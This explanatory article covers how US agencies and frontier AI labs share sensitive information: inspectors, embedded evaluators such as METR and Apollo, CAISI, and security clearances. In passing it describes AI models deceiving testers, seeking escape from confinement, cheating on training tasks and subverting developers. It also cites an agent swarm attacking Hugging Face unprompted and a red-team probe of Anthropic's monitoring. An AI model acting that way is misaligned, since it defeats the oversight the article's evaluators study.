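# Government liaisons, security clearances and classified briefings at frontier AI labs

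## What the labs know, what governments know, and what has been proposed

Government liaisons, security clearances and classified briefings let states exchange sensitive information with frontier labs, the private companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, researchers and officials in the United States have proposed placing government staff inside the labs, clearing selected lab employees to read secret intelligence, and having both sides warn each other about dangerous models and hostile users. A little of this already happens by agreement, but most of it has not been put into practice.

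The US government funded and helped to develop earlier strategic technologies, so its officials knew what those technologies could do. It has not played that role in frontier AI, and the proposals respond to the resulting gap in its knowledge. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued in a 2025 blog post that private companies hold critical information about the capabilities of the newest models, and that neither the government nor the public can respond properly without it.

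### A gap in both directions

A lab normally runs its strongest models internally before selling them, and may never sell some of them. In *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino warn that internal models are often more capable than released ones, while testing of them remains voluntary and uneven. Lab staff know what these models can do and what went wrong in testing, for instance whether a model deceived its testers or looked for a way out of the computers that confine it. They can also see which accounts probe the safeguards, and with what requests.

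Intelligence agencies collect information on which foreign services want to steal a lab's model weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone who has them run the model. CSET considers American weights vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party and lists other states, criminals and terrorist groups as further threats. Government specialists also know what weapons work requires. By 2025 frontier models were outperforming 94% of expert virologists on one extensive benchmark. But Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, notes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that the benchmark measures knowledge and not weaponization. Whether a model's textbook knowledge would help a weapons programme depends on where such programmes get stuck, and the people who know that work under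 secrecy rules.

Suppose a user asks a model several questions about one difficult step in handling a pathogen. The lab can see the questions but cannot tell whether the user is a graduate student or a procurement agent. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign programme has stalled at that step, but it cannot see the user's account. Neither has a warning until someone combines what the lab and the agency know.

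The government can avoid part of the problem by having people with access to classified information test the models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear arsenal within the Energy Department, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and CSET cites this as a working partnership. CSET also wants the government's testers to continue working with the national laboratories on evaluations that use classified chemical and biological data. With this kind of testing, the government doesn't have to explain weapons design to a software company. But engineers who learn only that a model failed, and not how, can do little to fix it.

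Without such an arrangement, labs and governments argue from different facts. Hersman blames this for the improvised way the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

### Classified information and who may see it

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law because its release would harm national security. The United States uses three levels, based on the harm officials expect from disclosure: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Agencies put some of the most sensitive material into separate compartments, and a person needs specific approval for each. Often an agency is mainly protecting how it learned a fact, rather than the fact itself. For example, a report that a foreign intelligence service has targeted a certain lab may reveal to that service that someone is reading its messages.

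A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a named person may receive classified information up to a stated level, provided the person needs it for work. A company needs a similar decision, called a facility clearance, before it can hold classified material or sponsor its staff for clearances. Vetting is a looser term for background checks on foreign ties or insider risk, and an employee can pass it without gaining access to classified information.

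In a classified briefing, officials share classified information with people entitled to hear it, normally in a secured room. Officials can reach people without a clearance through either a one-time read-in or a tear line. A one-time read-in lets someone hear one classified item on one occasion. A tear line is the part of an intelligence report written at a lower classification so that more people can read it.

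The people a government might send to a lab have different powers. A liaison passes information between the lab and the government and cannot give orders. A resident inspector works permanently at the site and has a right of access and a duty to report any findings, so the lab cannot decline to answer questions. An embedded evaluator is a tester from outside the company, not necessarily an official, who has standing access to its models, though that access may be limited in practice. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, observed that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but that the companies can limit those firms' access and choose to do without their evaluations.

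### The government bodies involved

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Rosen and Covino consider the director's office the natural hub for classified threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking or misusing a system, how, and why. In October 2026, President Trump also put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. The group has 120 days to produce recommendations and will review, among other things, how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

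The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secret networks. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave it a formal role in judging AI models. The order required agencies to build, by 1 August, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The NSA administers the tests. Labs may then choose to give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing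 AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are. A lab without cleared staff could be similarly unable to judge the classified part.

The third body, CAISI, is tiny by comparison, but the labs deal with it most directly. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered agencies in late September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The proposals of 2024 to 2026 predate this last change, so CAISI is still the more convenient name.

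CAISI cannot compel a lab to do anything and works through voluntary agreements. It announced the first of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can learn little about a model's dangerous knowledge if it refuses to answer their questions. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

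Rosen and Covino read the existing agreements as giving access only to models that a company intends to release, which would leave out the strongest internal ones. NIST mentions unreleased models, but that could mean only models awaiting release. CAISI's legal status also limits this access. In May, Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that CAISI still lacked permanent standing in law, although some lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it.

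The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Rosen and Covino think CAISI needs at least $84 million. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days in the spring of 2026, when White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

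It is unclear to whom CAISI's staff now answer. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but both suggest that CAISI's staff are moving closer to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that they fear the centre's findings will be altered or muted, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. The uncertainty makes it harder for labs to decide how much to confide in CAISI.

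The division of labour is unsettled, as the addressees of one memorandum show. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI in national security and calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and protection of their models from foreign adversaries. Its fifteen addressees include the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the FBI, but not the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the only body with testing agreements at all the major American labs.

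### Loss of control, theft and misuse

The same proposals address two kinds of risk. One is that spies steal models, or that terrorists or states misuse them. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers both. It examines how the federal government would detect and respond to the threat in three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals model weights, and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

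The reasons for joint planning are practical. All three emergencies could move fast, and all would begin at a company or with its product, so officials would need to know whom to call there. Theft or escape would also put a copy of the model on computers that neither the lab nor the government controls.

Officials would need quite different information beforehand, however. In the loss-of-control scenario, a lab's AI system first speeds up the company's own research two- or threefold, and the next generation speeds it up about tenfold. Tests suggest that the new system is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. A few employees are alarmed but do not know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. National security officials have heard of the danger but give it lower priority than China and AI-enabled weapons. All the useful evidence is inside the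 company: how much of the research the model now does, how it scored on tests for deception, and what the safety staff say to each other. The scenario need not involve a foreign intelligence service, and the engineers would learn nothing new about the danger from a Top Secret clearance.

Information about theft flows largely the other way, from governments to labs. A lab can watch its own networks, but it is more likely to learn from an intelligence agency that a particular state has targeted it, and how. Misuse lies in between, because recognising it takes both what the lab knows about the user and what the agency knows about the weapons programme. An arrangement that works well for one danger can therefore be nearly useless for another. Cleared staff, for example, help a lab guard against spies but do little for officials who need to learn that a model has begun to behave strangely. An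 inspector or a telephone hotline would serve those officials better.

Even an inspector could not give the government information that the lab itself lacks. In the same scenario, for example, the evaluators do not believe they could tell if the system were lying to them.

Government testing in 2026 focuses more on misuse than on other risks. The June order concerns cyber capabilities, and CAISI's core work covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Rosen and Covino recommended that CAISI extend its testing to loss of control and the automation of AI research. Omitting these looks harder to defend after a year in which, according to the Associated Press, reports of out-of-control AI agents mounted.

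### The proposals side by side

The table records the main elements of six proposals and policies. A dash means that the element is not among them.

| Proposer | Date | Staff inside labs | Clearances for lab staff | Intelligence to labs | Reports to government | Voluntary for labs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | July 2024 | Yes | — | — | Yes | Not stated |
| CSET | 2025 | — | — | Yes | Yes | Partly; legislation for some disclosures |
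| Rosen and Covino (IAPS) | Spring 2026 | — | — (outside experts only) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| President Trump, executive order | 2 June 2026 | — | — | — | Early access to models | Yes |
| President Trump, NSPM-11 | 5 June 2026 | — | Vetting only | Yes | Through joint testing | Yes |
| Hersman | July 2026 | — (shared centre instead) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the six proposals, only the oldest would station government auditors inside the companies, and only it is built around a detailed loss-of-control scenario. The later ones favour exchanging information over inspection, and most let the labs choose whether to take part. Only Hersman's clearly combines intelligence for the labs with security clearances for some of the people who would receive it, though the others that promise intelligence would also need cleared recipients as soon as the material was secret.

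## Placing government staff inside the labs

A government can place someone inside a lab and still learn very little. How much it learns depends on what that person is allowed to see, who can remove them and whom they must inform. People use "embedded" to describe at least four jobs that differ on these points.

### Four designs

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints | What the person sees | Who receives the reports |
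|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison | The sending agency | The agency, with the lab's consent | Whatever lab staff choose to share | The agency, with its answers going back to the lab |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator's own funders, or the lab | So far, the lab | The models and records listed in an agreement | The lab and, within agreed limits, the public |
| Resident inspector | The government, which may recover the cost from the industry | The government alone | Anything relevant to safety, by legal right | The inspector's agency |
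| Secondee | The home agency, the lab, or both | Both, by agreement | Whatever the job at the lab requires | A manager at the lab |

A liaison is useful when the government and the lab both want to talk. If an agency learns that a foreign service is sending malicious emails to a lab's engineers, the liaison knows whom to call. But a lab with an embarrassing test result can leave the liaison out of the meeting where it is discussed.

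Government officials on loan to a lab may see more than any other government staff placed there, but report the least to their agencies. An official on loan to a lab's security team would learn of every serious intrusion attempt, but would have to keep that information within the lab for as long as the loan lasted. If an agency expected secret reports from these officials, labs would soon stop accepting them. The government benefits later, when the official returns knowing how a lab works. Federal law already lets the Pentagon lend civilian employees to private companies in this way.

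Unlike most officials, embedded evaluators have the technical skill to run their own experiments, but they work under an agreement that the lab can refuse to renew. Only a resident inspector would keep access after a dispute with the lab. No US lab has one, and creating the post would almost certainly take legislation. An agency could write access into a government contract instead, but a lab could then avoid inspection by turning down the contract.

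### The 2024 proposal for resident inspectors

Wasil and colleagues proposed stationing government auditors inside companies whose AI systems have major implications for national security. The auditors would have privileged access to security-relevant information, attend meetings with company staff and regularly interview employees about safety and security.

Two cheaper measures would supplement the auditors. First, an agency such as CAISI, or the government's civilian cyber defence agency, would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly. Interviewers would ask which capabilities had most impressed staff, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, what worried them about national security, and what they thought of the company's safety plans and culture. Second, the government would run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI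 emergency. It could set up a new line or add specialists to an existing one, such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. New whistleblower provisions could protect or reward callers.

The interviews were meant to fill a gap in formal reporting. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government the results of their safety tests. But if an engineer noticed something alarming during development, outside a formal test, the company had no duty to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which widened the gap by ending the requirement to report test results.

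Wasil and colleagues also distinguish detecting a threat from telling someone who can act on it. A junior official might get a worrying call and not know whom to tell. A senior one might dismiss a model that speeds up AI research because it doesn't look like a weapon. They therefore want a federal office for AI emergencies, with contact lists, drills and triggers agreed in advance. In their account, auditors only detect threats, so an inspector without such an office could learn of a danger early and still fail to get anyone to act on it.

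The proposal describes the auditors' job in a few sentences and doesn't list what privileged access would include. Judging by the emergencies they are meant to catch, auditors would need at least the status of training runs, test results for every model in internal use, incident records, and details of the security around the weights. They would also need to test internal models with the safeguards off. They would not need a copy of the weights, and they would rarely need customers' conversations except when investigating suspected misuse.

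### An inspector's week

No official holds this post at an American lab, so any description of the working week is partly guesswork. But labs have already shown outside reviewers many of the records an inspector would read.

The inspector might begin the week by checking which training runs are under way, how much computing power they use, and whether engineers have changed the tasks on which a model practises. The tasks matter because a model that earns its reward by cheating may learn to cheat more generally. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has obtained this kind of access at OpenAI. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the access covers training checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), relevant training data and records of interventions in training.

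An inspector could also ask about the models that the lab uses but does not sell. Anthropic based part of its February 2026 risk report on unpublished tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and a survey of how its staff used the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw some of this material, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A reviewer gets such figures once per report, but an inspector could ask for them every week and would notice a change in the pace of research sooner.

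The incident log records each time monitoring software caught an AI agent attempting something forbidden, and how the engineers responded. A short log may only mean that the monitoring is poor. In a three-week exercise, a METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An inspector would therefore need to test the monitoring as well as read the log.

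On another day the inspector sits in on a safety meeting, then talks to researchers in private. For a 2025 pilot review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents and written answers and let it interview key employees. Interviews can reveal what documents omit, such as that the safety team asked for a delay and was turned down.

Most weeks the inspector would file a routine report, but the inspector and the agency need to agree beforehand on what justifies an immediate call to Washington. Sensible triggers would include a model acting outside its confines, a test score above an agreed threshold, signs that someone had copied the weights, and managers overruling a request from safety staff to stop a run. A refusal to let the inspector see something should also count, since a lab hiding a problem would probably start by restricting access. After a call, the agency would still have to decide whether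 to press the lab to pause, send specialists or wait, and too many false alarms would get its staff into the habit of waiting.

Testers who work outside a lab miss much of what happens inside it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models under voluntary agreements, often before release. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institute can measure how well a model hacks or answers questions about virology, and it can run the same tests on models from several labs. But it learns about training runs, incidents and internal arguments only if a lab volunteers the information, and no British law gives it a right of entry. This matters little if the danger is that a customer will misuse a finished product, but testing before release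 may come too late if the danger arises while the lab is training a model or using it internally.

### Nuclear plants and banks

Wasil and colleagues took their model from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors in the United States and has kept inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. By long-standing practice, at least two inspectors work at each operating site, and none stays at one site for more than seven years. The operator must give them a rent-free office. Under federal regulations (10 CFR 50.70), resident inspectors have the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. Plant staff are not allowed to tell one another that an inspector has arrived.

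The legal basis is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which empowers the Commission to inspect the activities it licenses. An operator that refused to admit inspectors would break the rules under which it may run a reactor. Operators pay for the inspectors' time through fees but have no say in who is sent.

Much of an inspector's work is checking the plant against its licence. The licence specifies, for example, how long a reactor may keep running while an emergency diesel generator is out of service. An inspector reads the control-room log, looks at the generator and counts the hours. Exceeding the limit is a violation even if the plant manager believes the reactor is safe. The inspector reports to a regional office, and the Commission decides on penalties and publishes most of the reports.

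Bank examiners have more discretion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assigns dedicated teams to the largest ones year-round. Federal law lets its examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question officers under oath. They check compliance with capital rules and also grade how well managers understand and control risk. An AI inspector would have to make similar judgements. The banks pay for their supervision through assessments, and examination reports stay confidential.

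Anthropic itself compares its outside evaluators to bank examiners, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company reasons that regulators put examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, but it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One reason is the number of people involved. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that big banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of settled procedure, while Anthropic had admitted six people.

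The larger difference is that AI labs have no equivalent of the reactor licence. If an inspector found that a training run had continued after safety staff asked for a halt, that would be alarming but would not violate a federal rule. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company writes its own framework and can revise it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new federal process whose details remain largely confidential. An official with a clearance might check a lab against secret standards that most of the lab's engineers could not read.

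Good rules would be hard to write even if Congress wanted them, because tests of AI models are much less conclusive than a check of whether a diesel generator starts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative much beyond the specific settings tested. A nuclear inspector also learns a great deal by walking around, whereas most of a lab's work happens on its internal systems. A right to enter the building would be of little use without an account on those systems, and an administrator can limit what an account displays.

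The first AI inspectors would therefore gather facts more than enforce rules. That is tolerable if the aim is to warn the government, since an alarming finding is useful even when the lab has broken no rule. But it weakens inspectors in a dispute, because the lab can answer that it has done nothing forbidden.

### Evaluators by invitation

Congress has not created inspectors, but in the autumn of 2026 two labs began to give outsiders access. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reported. In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess the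 training process as well as finished models. He urged governments to require the same of other labs.

One of his reasons was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evaluators with such access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

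Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Among other things, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. This promise is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because an auditor who visited once a year could satisfy it.

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators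 had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove the conflict of interest but limit the work to what donors will support.

Anthropic took the more substantial step on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has six members, with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.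 METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

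OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors may see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

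OpenAI restricts access to its staff much more tightly than Anthropic does. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the company must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Thezvi reports that Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. He welcomes the programme but considers it well short of Altman's pledge.

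Wasil and colleagues wanted interviews because worried employees are often the first to notice a danger, but an employee who has to be introduced through the company is less likely to speak freely. OpenAI's staff had another reason to be cautious. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company had fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. In November, OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

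Anthropic has so far come closer to fulfilling its pledge than OpenAI has, although OpenAI's list of shared resources includes source code, while Anthropic withholds model architecture. Both labs chose their own evaluators. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles that he wants Congress to write into law. The voluntary arrangements announced so far inform outsiders mainly through published reports, so an official might learn of a problem from METR's website at the same time as everyone else.

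### The trade-secret objection

Labs fear that anyone with an employee's access could take what they learn to a competitor. A training method may be worth more than the model it produced, and a person can remember it without copying a file. In October two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). One said the parties were discussing whether to have lab employees watch evaluators work and whether to bar evaluators from serving at two labs at once. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

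Some of these precautions are reasonable. METR's team at Anthropic already works apart from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects, and those colleagues cannot see the team's work. Barring simultaneous postings does little harm if there are enough evaluators. But having a lab employee sit in would prevent the private interviews that METR has asked developers to allow.

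Government inspectors in the nuclear and banking industries have handled commercial secrets for decades. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. An inspector can also report in confidence to an agency, which gives the lab less reason to black out passages, but the public may never see the report. Under METR's arrangement, the findings become public, but some of the evidence may not.

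Neither arrangement settles what to do when the secret is itself evidence of risk. Anthropic does not share its architecture with METR because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Yet an architecture could determine whether a model's reasoning appears as text that people can monitor, and OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess whether reasoning behind subversion could be detected. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, but the company still makes that decision. A resident inspector with a statutory right of access could take a dispute over access to a court or an agency head.

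### Evaluators with the government behind them

In September 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht proposed a compromise between invited evaluators and government inspectors. He wants Washington to demand access for independent evaluators and rely on them for information about what happens inside the labs. They would monitor each lab continuously and investigate after an incident. At each lab, a few people would read the company's Slack, sit in its cafeteria, go through its logs and ask to speak to executives. Leicht wants them to watch the company as well as its models because many dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training run, come long before there is a product to test.

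He gives several reasons for not sending officials. He says the government lacks the expertise. The NSA can run some evaluations and CAISI has talented staff, but he doubts the administration fully trusts CAISI. Agencies are also fighting over who will control AI policy, so a team built inside one department could become useless if another won. Evaluators already know the labs' culture, whereas he imagines a safety team leaving the table when NSA staff sat down. He also thinks involving government officials in a company's daily business would be too intrusive and too close to what the Chinese Communist Party does.

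The shortage of expertise and the struggle between agencies are the strongest parts of this case. CAISI's turmoil in 2026 suggests that expertise placed in one department may not stay there. The argument from culture is weaker. Employees talk freely to evaluators partly because evaluators are not the government, and they might stop if they knew that the White House could ask for a readout. Leicht accepts that the relationship would become more adversarial, but thinks evaluators could withstand this once their authority came from outside the lab. They would still have lost part of the advantage that makes him prefer them to officials.

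Leicht's mechanism needs no new law. A senior White House official would call a chief executive and ask the company to let the evaluators in. If the evaluators saw something dangerous, they could call someone in government with the power to intervene. Leicht expects the labs to comply because they plan to go public or want good relations with the administration. He calls this objectionable and would prefer legislation, but he doubts that Congress will act in time.

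A telephone call to the evaluators is quick, but an administration that preferred not to hear about a problem could choose not to call. A resident inspector would have a duty to report whether or not anyone asked. The evaluators' standing is also less secure than Leicht suggests when he writes that almost everyone likes them. Curi (2026) noted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much early AI safety work came. A White House that shared this suspicion could pick friendlier evaluators.

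Leicht would gradually make the arrangement more durable, starting with memoranda of understanding and then using contracts or an industry body that sets standards under government guidance, like the one in the US brokerage industry. The US AI Safety Institute has previously partnered with a private tester, Scale AI, to develop tests for frontier models, but developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Under Leicht's plan, the government could ask for the findings.

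The government would still need people who could understand the answers it got. Leicht admits that the evaluators may grow too close to the labs that host them and will need government oversight, which takes expert staff. CAISI is the obvious place for those staff. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

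## Giving lab staff security clearances

To share secret information with a lab, an agency needs someone there who may lawfully hear it, which in the United States normally means an employee with a security clearance. The government set up its present system for clearing companies in 1993, mainly for contractors that needed classified information to make something the government was buying. The system is a poor fit for a lab that needs to hear about a spying operation against it, because the lab doesn't need that information to supply the government with anything.

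### From sponsorship to access

A person can apply for a security clearance only through an employer, which sponsors them by telling the government that their work requires access to classified information. The employer also needs a facility clearance.

The employee then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant. Most cases go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency that makes 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

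An official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant a clearance by weighing the applicant's file against guidelines from the Director of National Intelligence. Adjudicators apply these guidelines differently. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study by the law and AI research institute LawAI, cites experts who said that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others may discount use from several years ago. The stricter approach could disqualify or deter a fair number of applicants from Silicon Valley.

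These are the latest average times for a first clearance in private industry:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported that DCSA presented the figures to an industry advisory committee in 2026. They look worse than the 227 and 156 days in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), but those covered only the fastest 90% of cases, while DCSA now averages every case. Older statistics are even less reliable, since GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that much of the data reported from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. It also found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance rose consistently from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

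The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives a more encouraging figure. The council, which oversees vetting reform across the government, reported that investigations for the highest-risk posts, including those with Top Secret access, took 60 days, down from 157. But that figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and the wait for a decision, which is now longer than the investigation. A file probably spends most of those 126 days in a queue. If so, the government could save a few lab employees several months by moving their files to the front, without vetting the employees any less thoroughly.

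Even after clearing someone, the government decides for each classified report whether that person needs to know its contents. For example, a lab that supplies models for classified military networks will have some cleared engineers, but their clearances don't entitle them to read a report about espionage against their employer.

After granting a clearance, agencies keep running automated checks on the holder's records. This system, called continuous vetting, replaced reinvestigations every few years, and about 984,000 industry employees are enrolled. An arrest or an unexplained debt can set off an alert, which an official must resolve. The council counted 9,000 pending alert investigations at the start of one quarter in 2026 and 27,000 at the end. Industry representatives complained to DCSA that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new programme, with no reliable date for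 when it will be resolved.

### The company's clearance and the secure room

To get a facility clearance, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it and show that it needs access to classified information. The usual proof is a form attached to a classified contract. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net, lists the lack of an obvious need for access among the top five reasons for rejection. A lab with a classified contract can meet the requirement, but one that only wants warnings about spies has a weaker formal case, even if it needs access more.

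The company's senior managers need personal clearances too, normally including the chief executive and the officers responsible for security and insider threats. The two processes can run at the same time. According to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, from the same job board, nobody gets access until both are complete.

There is no official average for how long a company waits. The job board's guide quotes DCSA as saying it cannot give a timeline because of "many variables". Some of the delay comes from applicants. Government officials interviewed for MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) said that more than half of companies' first submissions contained errors or gaps. Companies said that DCSA pointed out the mistakes a few at a time, so each correction led to another round. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the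 government, collected its evidence from 105 organisations, many unhappy with DCSA, so its findings are most useful for showing where companies get stuck.

A cleared company needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises, and for compartmented intelligence it needs an accredited room, usually called a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). These rooms have controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping, and people leave their phones outside. MITRE found the accreditation process uneven and unpredictable, and recommended that the Pentagon provide more government-hosted rooms for companies to share.

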